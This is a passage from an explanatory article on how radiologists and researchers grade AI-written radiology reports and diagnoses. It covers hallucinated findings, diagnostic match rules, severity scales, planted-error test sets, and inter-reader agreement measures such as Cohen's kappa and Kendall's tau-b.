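CRIMSON uses only abnormal findings because radiologists vary so much in which normal ones they mention. Corbière and colleagues object that this hides important omissions. If a doctor orders a CT to look for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), "no pulmonary embolism" answers the main question, but CRIMSON would not detect if a report left this out.

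The constructed candidate shows how much a single score can leave out. CRIMSON weights each finding by its clinical importance. Suppose the effusion and the pneumonia each have a weight of 0.5, the mildly enlarged heart has a weight of 0.25, and the wrong side is the only significant error of detail.

Naming the wrong side halves the credit for the effusion to 0.25, and the enlarged heart gets its full 0.25. The invented pneumonia subtracts 0.5, so the final score is 0. A report that called everything normal would also score 0, although it would give a doctor a very different picture of the patient. The score also depends on the weights. If the enlarged heart had a weight of 0.5, the candidate report would score 0.25, higher than the all-normal report.

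### Settling the rules in advance

Written instructions can contradict themselves. Bologna and colleagues tested a prompt that tells a language model to match findings only if they are on the same side. The same prompt then lists the wrong side as an error in a finding that is otherwise correct. It calculates the score as follows:

> Score = matches ÷ (matches + 2 × significant errors + 0.5 × insignificant errors)

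Suppose the invented pneumonia and the wrong side are the only significant errors in the constructed candidate. Two graders can both follow the prompt and still score it differently. One who matches the two effusions finds two matches, two significant errors and three insignificant ones, for a score of 0.27. One who does not match them finds one match, three significant errors and two insignificant ones, for a score of 0.125.

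The prompt for GREEN, another automated tool, has a similar problem. It contains instructions to count false and missing findings but also to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, and a false or missing finding appears in only one.

Experts who grade by hand need written answers to these questions before they start, preferably with examples:

- Which sections of the report should they grade, and which statements can they ignore?
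- Which signs belong to one finding, and which are findings of their own?
- Do contradictory statements match, and do findings on opposite sides?
- Are several wrong details in one match one error or several?
- Is a detail an error if the reference doesn't give it?
- When should they check an unsupported finding against the images?
- Where do they record a claim about an earlier scan?
- Does the reason for the exam change the importance of a finding?

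Graders should also record what the candidate got right. In *MetricEval-BodyCT* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), radiologists logged errors in nine categories but did not list the correct findings, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from their marks alone. The details of each finding are worth grading too. Of the 1,582 errors, 518 (33%) concerned certainty, severity, location, comparison, measurement or description, and a grader who checked only whether each finding was present would have missed most of these. That share comes from reports with planted errors, so it may not hold for real systems.

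## Grading diagnoses for relevance, likelihood and fit to the findings

A diagnosis is an inference from the image and from what the doctor knows about the patient, so it can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. A finding such as a pneumothorax, by contrast, is either present or absent, even if experts disagree about it. To grade a diagnosis, experts need to ask whether the evidence the model cites is real and relevant, whether the diagnosis fits that evidence, and how likely it is given what is known about the case.

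In the invented example below, a brain MRI shows a single lesion whose rim brightens after an injection of contrast dye (ring enhancement). Surgeons later confirm that it is an abscess, a pocket of pus. Before surgery, glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, would have been a reasonable guess because it can look much the same.

| Suggested diagnosis | Evidence cited | Real? | Relevant? | Fits the evidence? | Likely? | Correct? |
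|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | Ring enhancement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several metastases | Several ring-enhancing lesions | No | Yes | Yes | Less so | No |
| Abscess | Infected sinus beside the lesion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abscess | No fever | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abscess | Mild age-related brain shrinkage | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A grader who checked only the final diagnosis would accept the last three answers and reject the first, the only one with sound reasoning from real evidence. The second and third answers contain fabricated findings, but one of them names the right disease. A model can therefore give a wrong diagnosis without hallucinating, or name the right disease despite describing the image falsely.

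### Diagnoses that fit invented findings

The Aachen group that reported the 74.4% hallucination rate had already tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. In *Revolution or risk?*, Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024) gave it 206 X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and angiograms (images of blood vessels). GPT-4V interpreted each image once without clinical information and once with it, producing 412 responses.

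When GPT-4V had clinical information, the team also asked it which imaging finding had led to its diagnosis. Four radiologists judged the answer plausible in 191 of 206 cases (92.7%). They also rated all 412 responses for "truthfulness" on two separate criteria. They judged the information valid, up to date and reliable in 149 responses (36.2%), and the findings visible in the image in 159 (39%). The paper describes the second figure as a share of findings, but its denominator is the number of responses.

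At least 32 of the 191 plausible answers rested on findings that the radiologists could not see, since only 159 responses had visible findings. The true number is probably much higher. Von der Stück and colleagues later judged 70.2% of image descriptions from seven models plausible for the stated diagnosis.

Huppertz and colleagues also divided GPT-4V's 258 fabrications by whether the image could have shown such a finding. A chest X-ray could show an enlarged heart, for example, but not a broken wrist. Only 33 of the fabrications were impossible findings, so a reader would have had to check the image to catch the other 225.

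A model can also reach a correct diagnosis without relying much on the image. In 47 cases, GPT-4V got the diagnosis wrong from the image alone but right once it had the patient's age, sex and main complaint. When given the same clinical information with a normal image of the same kind, GPT-4V recognized only 4 of the 47 images as normal. It had probably based most of those correct diagnoses on the clinical information.

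A model can also get the diagnosis wrong without inventing anything. In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a free online collection. Two neuroradiologists recorded hallucinated findings (abnormalities that were not there) separately from inaccurate descriptions, wrong locations, misidentified scan types and overlooked abnormalities.

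Google's Gemini 2.0 hallucinated findings in 17% of cases but gave the wrong main diagnosis in 65%. So in at least 48 of the 100 cases, its main diagnosis was wrong even though it hallucinated no findings. Some of those errors may have come from its descriptions of real findings, which were inaccurate in 35% of cases. The highest hallucination rate was 42%, which is listed for Grok-2-vision in the paper's results table but for Qwen 2.5 in its text.

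One hallucinated finding, in a patient with lymphoma, was a "dural tail," a strip of thickened brain lining beside a tumor. A dural tail is typical of meningioma, a tumor of that lining. A grader who read only the text would therefore find a diagnosis of meningioma convincing.

### Real evidence and relevant evidence

Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, developed a scheme that separates whether evidence exists from whether it matters. Their models read patients' notes, not images, and were meant to help a radiologist who suspects a disease search a long medical record for supporting evidence.

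The team tested two language models, Flan-T5 XXL and Mistral-Instruct, on 16 patient-diagnosis pairs. Half came from a public database of intensive care records and half from emergency patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. For each note, the model first answered whether the patient had the condition or was at risk of it. If so, it summarized the evidence. The team compared the models with an older search method that could only copy sentences from the notes.

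Three neuroimaging radiologists with 8, 15 and 25 years of experience graded the results. They imagined that they were reading an emergency patient's scan and were worried about the diagnosis in question. For each piece of evidence, they first checked whether it was present in the note. Software highlighted similar sentences, but if these didn't match the evidence, the radiologists read the whole note. They then rated the relevance of any evidence that was present:

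| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very useful | Clearly relevant and likely to inform the diagnosis | Recent brain surgery and blood thinners, for bleeding in the skull |
| Useful | Relevant and may inform the diagnosis | A calcified clot in a brain artery, for a stroke; the clot may be old |
| Partially useful | Only some of several reasons are relevant | Seizures, an abscess, chemotherapy and radiation, for tissue damage from cancer treatment |
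| Weak correlation | A plausible but weak link | A motorcycle accident, for air inside the skull |
| Not useful | Irrelevant | Risk of a heart infection, for disease of the brain's small vessels |

The radiologists found 47.7% of Mistral-Instruct's evidence useful on the public records and 59.0% on the hospital's own records. For Flan-T5, the figures were 41.5% and 48.4%, and for the older search method they were 34.4% and 39.7%.

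On average, 9.4% of Flan-T5's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's was hallucinated. Some of the hallucinated evidence was what a doctor would expect to find. For a patient with suspected demyelination, the loss of the insulation around nerve fibers, Flan-T5 hallucinated damage to the fibers themselves and numbness and tingling in the arms and legs. Mistral-Instruct falsely reported that one patient had a history of the condition the radiologist was asking about.

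Like those of other text-only systems, these percentages cannot be compared with hallucination rates for models that read images, because the radiologists checked the evidence against the notes and not the scans.

It makes sense to ask whether evidence exists before rating its relevance, since evidence that doesn't exist can't support a diagnosis. But because the radiologists did not rate the relevance of hallucinated evidence, the results don't show how much of it would have been persuasive. An invented history of the suspected disease is more dangerous than an invented motorcycle accident. Graders could record this difference by rating how relevant hallucinated evidence would be if it were true.

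The relevance scale is also flawed because "partially useful" describes a mixture of relevant and irrelevant reasons, while the other ratings describe how strong the evidence is. An excellent reason paired with a useless one gets the same rating as a mediocre reason paired with a useless one. Grading each reason separately would remove the need for this category.

Relevant evidence can also count against a diagnosis. In the demyelination case, the radiologist preferred the older search method because it found passages from the pathology report showing that the patient had a glioma instead. The two conditions can look alike on MRI, and doctors often need a biopsy to tell them apart. A grading form should therefore record whether evidence supports or weakens the diagnosis.

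The radiologists' relevance ratings had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. But all three rated the same evidence for only one patient and one diagnosis, ten items in all, so one different rating could have changed the kappa noticeably. The kappa also does not measure agreement on whether the evidence was present.

### Likelihood and fit

Graders can't rely on a model's stated confidence to judge how likely a diagnosis is. Huppertz and colleagues asked GPT-4V to rate its certainty from 0 to 10, and it gave ratings from 4 to 8. The ratings were not significantly related to accuracy, and fewer than half of the diagnoses it rated 8 were correct.

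In *Less Likely Brainstorming*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2023) had a neurologist rate the likelihood and fit of AI-written interpretations of brain MRI. The models worked from radiologists' written findings, not the scans. Unusually, the team wanted the models to suggest relevant but less likely diagnoses, to help keep radiologists from settling too early on the obvious one.

A typical prompt ended with a phrase such as "absence of restricted diffusion makes it unlikely to be." Restricted diffusion is an MRI sign that water is moving less freely through tissue, often because of a recent stroke, so "acute infarct" (a recent stroke) completes the sentence well.

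The neurologist sorted each interpretation into one of three groups: relevant and likely, relevant but less likely, or irrelevant. For those that were relevant but less likely, the neurologist also graded the match with the findings:

- High: among the five diagnoses that best complete the statement.
- Medium: relevant and sensible, but less obvious than those five.
- Low: relevant, but so rare that it is hardly worth mentioning.

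The neurologist rated 150 interpretations from each of three models and 30 from radiologists, without knowing which ones humans had written. The neurologist also marked any content absent from the original findings as a hallucination, regardless of the other ratings.

| Source | Likely | High match | Medium match | Low match | Irrelevant | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-LL | 6.7% | 40.7% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
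| MLE | 7.3% | 50.0% | 22.1% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 30.0% |
| Brainstorm | 6.7% | 42.0% | 32.6% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| Radiologists | 3.3% | 76.7% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The results for Brainstorm, the team's own model, show why hallucinations needed a separate mark. It hallucinated in 50 of its 150 interpretations, but only 25 of the 150 were irrelevant or in the wrong likelihood group, so at least 25, or one in six, were relevant and in the right group but still contained something invented. Most of the models' hallucinations were extra findings attached to the diagnosis, as in "an acute infarction although this is limited by the presence of contrast enhancement," where the findings did not mention enhancement.

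The team was more interested in medium matches than high ones, because radiologists would probably think of the high matches themselves. Anyone using the scale for ordinary diagnoses would need to favor high matches instead and reverse the likelihood rating, since "relevant and likely" counted as an error in this task.

One neurologist did all the grading, so there is no measure of how consistently experts would apply the scale. The boundary between high and medium grades depends on which five diagnoses the grader has in mind. Graders could draw this boundary more consistently by agreeing on a list for each case before they see the models' answers.

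### When a diagnosis counts as correct

If the correct diagnosis is known, graders can compare the model's answer with it and classify the answer as an exact match, more specific, broader, merely related or wrong. The neuroradiology study and the GPT-4V study used different cutoffs for counting an answer as correct.

Meddeb and colleagues required an answer to identify the exact disease, but it could be more or less specific than the reference diagnosis. For example, they accepted "acute ischemic stroke" for a stroke in the territory of the right middle cerebral artery. "Familial cavernomatosis" was wrong for amyloid angiopathy, although both diseases leave similar dark spots on one type of MRI.

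Huppertz and colleagues accepted a broader diagnosis only if its symptoms and imaging findings did not differ much from those of the specific disease. They accepted "peripheral artery disease" for a narrowed artery in the thigh but rejected "vasculopathy," which means a disease of the blood vessels, as too vague. They also rejected "tuberculosis" for miliary tuberculosis, a form that spreads through the body in tiny spots and looks different on a scan.

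The table applies each written rule to examples from both studies.

| Match level | Correct diagnosis | Model's answer | Neuroradiology study | GPT-4V study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Amyloid angiopathy | Amyloid angiopathy | Correct | Correct |
| More specific | Ischemic stroke | Stroke of the right middle cerebral artery | Correct | No stated rule |
| Broader but equivalent | Narrowed thigh artery | Peripheral artery disease | Correct | Correct |
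| Broader, not equivalent | Miliary tuberculosis | Tuberculosis | Correct | Wrong |
| Related | Amyloid angiopathy | Familial cavernomatosis | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Benign nodular brain tumor | Scarring of the hippocampus | Wrong | Wrong |

The GPT-4V rule is better for broad answers because it limits how vague they can be. Taken literally, the other rule would accept "vascular disease" for a stroke. Von der Stück and colleagues later tightened the GPT-4V rule by also requiring that the broader diagnosis lead to comparable treatment. This test is sensible, but graders need to know how doctors would treat each disease to apply it.

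Answers that are more specific than the reference diagnosis also need checking. If the reference diagnosis is only "ischemic stroke" and the model also names the artery, that detail may be invented. Graders can accept the diagnosis and still check the image for the detail.

Neither study gave credit for a related diagnosis. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it puts an answer that would have led a doctor to the right tests in the same group as one that would not have helped at all.

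In the neuroradiology study, OpenAI's o1 graded the answers, although it was one of the five models tested, and two of the authors then checked its grading. They didn't know which model or neuroradiologist had given an answer, but they could see whether it came from a human or an AI. This grading method is unlikely to explain the large gap between the five neuroradiologists, who averaged 86.2%, and Gemini 2.0, the best model at 35%. It could matter more for small differences between models.

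### Lists of possible diagnoses

Models often give several possible diagnoses, as radiologists do. Top-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first N suggestions. In the neuroradiology study, Gemini 2.0 had a top-1 accuracy of 35% and a top-3 accuracy of 52%.

Top-N accuracy can only stay the same or rise as N increases, so it can't be interpreted without knowing N. GPT-4V's accuracy with clinical information rose from 29.1% to 63.6% when the Aachen radiologists also counted its differential diagnoses. The radiologists did not limit how many diagnoses the model could list, so the higher figure is not comparable with a top-3 accuracy.

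Grading is also complicated when one brain scan shows several diseases. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the written findings of 4,293 brain MRI reports with 9,973 diagnoses. They counted a patient as correct only if the model found every diagnosis, a "complete match". The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 87.1% with one suggestion for each diagnosis and 97.6% with three. The reference had only 15 disease categories plus "normal," so three guesses covered a good part of the possibilities.

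Top-N accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the other diagnoses on the list. A list with the right diagnosis and two absurd ones scores the same as a list with the right diagnosis and two sensible ones. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues used three additional ratings to judge whole lists. They gave a Google model the text of 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, without the images. Twenty general physicians worked on the same cases, first alone and then with either the model or ordinary search tools.

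Nineteen specialists graded the lists. They read the full case, including the final diagnosis, and wrote their own list before looking at the others. They then rated each list's quality by how close it came to the final diagnosis, on a scale developed by Bond and colleagues:

- 5: it includes the correct diagnosis.
- 4: it includes something very close, but not an exact match.
- 3: it includes something closely related that might have helped.
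- 2: it includes something related that was unlikely to help.
- 1: nothing in it is related to the correct diagnosis.

The specialists also rated how appropriate each list was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and how comprehensive, from 1 (major candidates missing) to 4 (all reasonable candidates included). For both ratings, they used their own list as the standard.

The model's lists included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for physicians working alone, 44.4% for those with search tools and 51.7% for those with the model. Another language model checked whether the lists included the correct diagnosis. The specialists gave 54% of the model's lists the top quality score, which also requires the correct diagnosis, and 55% the top score for comprehensiveness. The model's lists averaged 4.34 for appropriateness, compared with 3.74 for those of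 unassisted physicians.

The quality scale gives partial credit for related diagnoses, which the neuroradiology and GPT-4V rules do not. But the specialists already knew the answer when they graded, so a diagnosis that was reasonable at the start of the case may have looked worse in hindsight. To judge whether a suggestion was reasonable, graders should see only what the model saw and learn the final diagnosis afterward.

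None of these ratings measures hallucination. When a model lists ten candidate diagnoses for a patient with one disease, at least nine will usually be wrong, as expected in a differential diagnosis. Graders who mark each wrong candidate as a hallucination would penalize the model for doing what the prompt asked. They should check whether the model presented the candidates as possibilities and whether the findings it cited for them are real.

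### Ratings of whole neurological reports

Other schemes apply several scales to a whole report. Ul Hassan, Adil and colleagues (2026), in *The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken*, asked two neurologists to assess reports that five AI systems and a simple rule-based program produced for nine brain tumor MRI scans. The neurologists scored each report from 0 to 5 on five scales, flagged critical errors and chose the report they would sign.

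The team's own system, NeuroFusion, was the only one without a critical error. Each of the others made critical errors in four to eight of the nine cases, but nine cases are too few to show that a system is safe. The neurologists also saw the reports in a fixed order, labeled A to F. If each label always stood for the same system, they could have learned to recognize the better ones.

The average ratings may also have hidden wrong diagnoses. On the three metastasis cases, the neurologists gave NeuroFusion an average of 3.47 and its predecessor 3.27. But in the full set of 60 metastasis cases, NeuroFusion named the right type of tumor in 75%, while its predecessor did so in only 7% and usually called the rest gliomas. In one example, the predecessor correctly reported swelling without a shift of the brain's midline, but it described a single lesion where the reference had several. Multiple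 lesions strongly suggest metastases, so leaving them out made the wrong diagnosis look reasonable.

*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar scheme for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Six clinicians and biomedical engineers compared three AI-written reports with the original clinical report. They used five-point scales to rate clinical correctness, coverage of findings, accuracy of findings, completeness and readiness for real use. None of the scales measures how likely a diagnosis is or whether the recorded signals support it.

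*BTReport* (2026) proposes a questionnaire for radiologists to rate hallucinations in brain tumor reports and, if they select "minor" or "major," specify the types they saw. They also rate factual accuracy, omissions and whether the text would help or harm treatment decisions. The questionnaire separates hallucinations from other errors, but a rating for the whole report would still not show which diagnosis depended on which invented finding.

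### What readers do with a model's suggestions

In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, Munich researchers Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025) asked six radiology residents to diagnose 40 difficult brain MRI cases, with arrows marking the abnormality in each scan. The residents used ordinary internet search for half of the cases and Perplexity, a search engine running on GPT-4, for the other half. They described the scans to Perplexity in words and could submit up to three diagnoses.

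The residents' answers included the correct diagnosis in 61.4% of cases with the model and 46.5% with ordinary search. The team also gave 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second and 1 if third. The median score was 1 with the model and 0 without it. The model made no significant difference to the residents' confidence or the time they took.

Three radiologists reviewed the model's answers for 113 of these cases and found hallucinations in 11.5% of the cases and 5.4% of the individual queries. As in the earlier GPT-4 study by Siepmann and colleagues, they checked the text against accepted radiological knowledge, not the patient's scan. A typical hallucination was a wrong description of how a disease looks on MRI.

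The model suggested the right diagnosis in 73 cases, but the residents left it out of their own answers in 13 of them. The model had listed an average of 7.6 possible diagnoses per case, so the residents still had to decide which ones fit the image. They found the right diagnosis in 10 of the 40 cases where the model had not suggested it.

Some poor suggestions resulted from the residents' input, which was inaccurate in 9.2% of cases. One resident described a malformation inside the brain as lying outside it. Others left out a telling feature or used a word with strong associations, such as "juxtacortical," which steered the model toward multiple sclerosis.

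Severin Schramm and colleagues, also in Munich, examined this problem in a larger study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. Twelve doctors each described 40 brain MRI scans and gave their three most likely diagnoses. They then saw suggestions that GPT-4.1 had based on their descriptions, and could revise their answers.

| Readers | Top-3 accuracy alone | Top-3 accuracy with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy of three models using the readers' descriptions |
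|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2–67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8–83.8% |

The least experienced readers gained the most, at 19.4 percentage points, while the neuroradiologists' gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. The models did best with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, which independent experts rated the most correct and complete. When a model works from a doctor's description, graders should therefore check that description against the scan before attributing a wrong diagnosis to the model. In another Munich study, *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, a ten-minute tutorial on using a language model also improved radiology residents' performance on brain MRI cases.

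A model's suggestions can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang and colleagues had six radiologists diagnose 500 brain MRI cases from written findings, with and without DeepSeek-R1. Overall accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6% with the model. The diagnosis changed in 128 cases, for the better in 104 and for the worse in 24. The model may not have caused all of these changes. In the paper's example, a radiologist read the same case twice, six weeks apart, and might have changed their mind without help.

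Schramm and colleagues' design avoids this uncertainty because readers commit to an answer before seeing the suggestions, then revise it afterward. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* used the same approach with five radiologists and brain tumor images. Evaluators who record both answers can see which suggestions changed a reader's mind and check whether the evidence behind those suggestions was real.

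## Grading clinical significance and measuring agreement between experts

Experts count the errors in an AI report and also grade how much each one matters, because two fabricated findings can have different consequences. A falsely reported collapsed lung could lead a doctor to put a tube in a healthy chest, while falsely reported mild wear in the spine would probably change nothing about the patient's care. Experts tend to agree less about how much an error matters than about whether there is one, and an evaluation has to measure both kinds of disagreement.

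### Scales for severity

On the simplest scale, an error is significant if it would change the patient's management or follow-up and insignificant otherwise. The ReXVal radiologists sorted errors this way, and the "a" and "b" in a RADPEER score make the same distinction for a whole report.

Two errors of the same kind, such as errors about the type of scan, can receive different grades. In one ReEvalMed example, a report referred the doctor to an earlier CT for details of an abnormal esophagus, and Li and colleagues changed the CT to an abdominal ultrasound. They class this error as significant, presumably because the doctor would look for the details in the wrong exam. In another example, they changed "Consider chest CT" to "CT can be considered," which they class as insignificant.

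Two levels put a missed brain hemorrhage in the same group as a missed gallbladder polyp. The four tiers in RadMatch separate them by how soon someone needs to act. Corbière and colleagues adapted the tiers from the American College of Radiology's guidance on communicating findings, though their "notable" tier is broader than the College's third category. These examples come from their instructions:

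| Tier | When someone needs to act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Within minutes | Acute pulmonary embolism, bowel perforation, breathing tube in the esophagus |
| Urgent | Within hours or days | Abscess, pneumonia with consolidation, new suspicious mass |
| Notable | Later, with follow-up, tests or treatment | 6 mm lung nodule on CT, small pleural effusion, enlarged heart |
| Routine | Never | 4 mm lung nodule on CT, simple kidney cyst, mild coronary calcification |

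The line between notable and routine determines whether an error counts as significant. Size limits make that line easy to apply, since any grader can tell 4 mm from 6 mm, but radiologists may still disagree with where it is drawn. When three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had graded significant, 21 of them to insignificant, and upgraded only 10 of those it had graded insignificant.

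A third type of scale grades the risk to the patient. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, used six levels:

- 0, no risk: no harm and no impact.
- 1, minor: minimal impact on decisions.
- 2, significant: may affect decisions but is unlikely to cause harm.
- 3, considerable: could lead to inappropriate decisions.
- 4, major: a high probability of harmful decisions.
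- 5, catastrophic: could cause severe harm or death.

This scale combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so an error with a small chance of killing the patient fits both level 2, because harm is unlikely, and level 5, because death is possible. "Significant" also has a weaker meaning here than in the two-level scale, so evaluators who publish a count of "significant hallucinations" should publish their definition with it.

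Lim and colleagues also had their readers grade reports by how much editing they needed, on a four-point scale: usable without changes, minor revision, major revision, or unusable. This is useful to a department that plans to edit AI drafts, but the grades don't distinguish dangerous reports from those that only need a lot of editing, since a report can need major revision because it contains a critical error or because it is badly written.

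The choice of cutoff can change which system looks better. In Seoul, MedGemma received RADPEER's worst grade, 3b, more often than the on-duty radiologists did. When the team also counted 2b, the grade for understandable but clinically significant misses, MedGemma's rate was lower than the radiologists' (27.9% against 30.3%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

### The reason for the scan

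Suppose a doctor orders a chest CT to check for a pulmonary embolism. The radiologist writes "no pulmonary embolism," and the AI report leaves this out. Nothing in the AI report is false, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question. Corbière and colleagues grade this omission as critical. They would grade it as routine if the doctor had ordered the scan for an unrelated reason.

In their example, the AI report also includes a pneumonia the patient doesn't have and wrongly rules out fluid in the lung tissue. Both errors are urgent, so the worst of the three is the omission, a type of error that most definitions of hallucination exclude.

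Under the same rule, "no hemorrhage" is critical if the doctor suspects a stroke, and "no recurrence" is notable if the patient is being followed for cancer. Such statements are routine if the request gives no reason, or only a general one such as screening.

The reason for the scan affects the grade of an invented finding less than the grade of an omission. An invented acute embolism is critical on any CT because a doctor would act on it. The reason matters more for small findings. An invented 4 mm lung nodule is normally graded routine because it falls under the size limit, but that limit doesn't apply if the doctor ordered the scan to look for nodules. Graders who don't know why the doctor ordered a scan are therefore likely to underrate omissions more than invented findings.

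Experts may also need to know the patient's history. A small pneumothorax in a patient who already has a chest tube is at most notable, as is a fracture that healed long ago.

### How radiologists graded planted errors

Corbière and colleagues' test set, MetricEval-BodyCT, shows how much radiologists' judgments of severity can differ from those of a test's organizer. The team used 100 CT reports, each from a different patient, from several US centers. Half were of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times and planted errors according to a plan that called for every error to be clinically significant. Of the 300 rewritten reports, 16 had no planted errors, 84 had one or two, 100 had three or four, and 100 had five to seven.

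Two of four board-certified radiologists independently compared each candidate with its reference, for 600 reads in total. They did not know which errors the model had planted. For each error they found, they recorded its category, its line in the report and whether the error would change the patient's management or follow-up. They also ranked the three versions of each report.

The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, or 2.6 per read. Hallucinated findings made up 57% of them, errors of certainty 14% and omissions 9%. Wrong severity, location, comparison, measurement and description each accounted for 2% to 6%. This mix is partly due to the plan, which assigned false findings rather than omissions to normal studies.

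The radiologists considered only 29% of the errors significant. The share was higher for chest reports (262 of 741, or 35%) than for abdominal ones (198 of 841, or 24%). Two radiologists read each report, so they had 2,144 opportunities to log a planted error as significant, but they logged only 460 significant errors in all.

The radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, which Corbière and colleagues attribute to added findings often being benign. They graded the other 29% significant, the same share as for all errors together, so hallucinations were as likely to be significant as other errors.

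The share of hallucinations that graders rated insignificant also fell as the number of planted errors rose, from 83% in reports with one or two to 74% and then 65% in those with the most. The longer lists of planted errors may have included more serious ones. Graders may also have judged a minor hallucination more harshly when the report was already full of mistakes, instead of judging each error entirely on its own.

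Organizers can't assume that an error they planted is significant just because they intended it to be. If the team had scored the reports by its plan, it would have greatly overstated the number of errors that the radiologists thought mattered. However, planted errors can't show how dangerous real AI hallucinations are.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of reports on which two readers give the same mark. It can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two readers check 100 reports for hallucinations, with these results:

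| | Reader B marks a hallucination | Reader B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A marks a hallucination** | 5 | 5 |
| **Reader A marks none** | 5 | 85 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 reports, so raw agreement is 90%, but in 85 of those 90 neither saw a problem. Two readers who each marked 10 reports at random would also agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each reader marks 10% of the reports, so by chance both would mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would mark 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

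> Kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa below 0 means that the readers agreed less often than they would have by chance.

Positive agreement is easier to interpret for rare errors because it ignores the reports that neither reader marked:

> Positive agreement = 2 × reports both marked ÷ (reports A marked + reports B marked) = 10 ÷ 20 = 50%

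When one of these readers marks a hallucination, there is a 50% chance that the other did too, which is much less reassuring than 90%.

Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. If both readers had marked the same 45 reports, neither had marked another 45, and each had marked 5 that the other had not, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. If each reader had instead marked only one of the 100 reports, and they had chosen different ones, raw agreement would be 98% and kappa slightly below zero. When a model rarely hallucinates, a low kappa may therefore be weak evidence that the readers are unreliable, and kappas from two systems with very different hallucination rates are hard to compare.

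A large study of human-written reports shows the same gap between raw and positive agreement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists check 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, for errors visible in the text alone, such as an impression that puts a left-sided finding on the right. Before the radiologists discussed their differences, their raw agreement was 97.9%, positive agreement was 79.4% and kappa was 0.78. At a second hospital, the same two radiologists reached a kappa of 0.85.

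That is good agreement, but the radiologists' task was easier than the task in most hallucination studies. A contradiction within a report is easy to see, and they did not have to interpret an image or grade severity.

Kappa for whole reports also counts two readers as agreeing when they mark the same report for different errors, such as an invented pneumonia and an effusion on the wrong side. Line anchoring would reveal the difference.

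### Kendall's tau-b

Kappa suits yes-or-no marks, while Kendall's tau-b suits counts and rankings. Tau-b is calculated from how two readers ordered every possible pair of reports. For example, if both readers found more errors in the first report than in the second, they ordered that pair the same way. Tau-b is based on the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered the opposite way, with an adjustment for ties. It can fall as low as −1, if one reader's order is the reverse of the other's. If there were no ties, a tau-b of 0.40 would mean that the readers ordered 70% of pairs the same way and 30% the opposite way.

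Corbière and colleagues used tau-b to compare the two radiologists who read each CT report:

| What the radiologists judged | Tau-b |
|---|---|
| Number of hallucinated findings | 0.82 |
| Total number of errors | 0.69 |
| Ranking by how well the impression answers the clinical question | 0.67 |
| Ranking by faithfulness to the reference | 0.65 |
| Number of significant errors | 0.40 |

The radiologists largely agreed on which reports contained more errors, but agreed much less on which contained more clinically significant errors. The 95% confidence intervals for agreement do not overlap (0.63 to 0.74 for total errors and 0.31 to 0.49 for significant errors).

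Small error counts could explain part of the difference. The radiologists logged fewer than one significant error per read, so a single disputed mark could easily change the order of two reports. But wrong measurements were even rarer, and their tau-b was 0.82. A reader can check a measurement against the reference, whereas significance is a judgment about what a doctor would do next.

The drop isn't always so large. In RadPref, the CRIMSON team's set of chest X-ray reports, average agreement among three radiologists was 0.89 on total errors and 0.77 on significant ones. All three specialized in heart and chest imaging, which may have given them similar ideas of what matters. The reports may also have been easier to rank because each pair had one written by MedGemma and one by a GPT model.

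Tau-b measures whether two readers rank reports in the same order by number of errors. Suppose reader A finds 1, 2 and 4 errors in three reports, and reader B finds 3, 4 and 9. Their tau-b is 1, the maximum, even though B found more than twice as many errors. Agreement on order is enough for deciding which of two systems is better, but an evaluator who wants to publish a hallucination rate also needs to know whether the readers' totals are similar.

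### Seven clinicians and 20 cases

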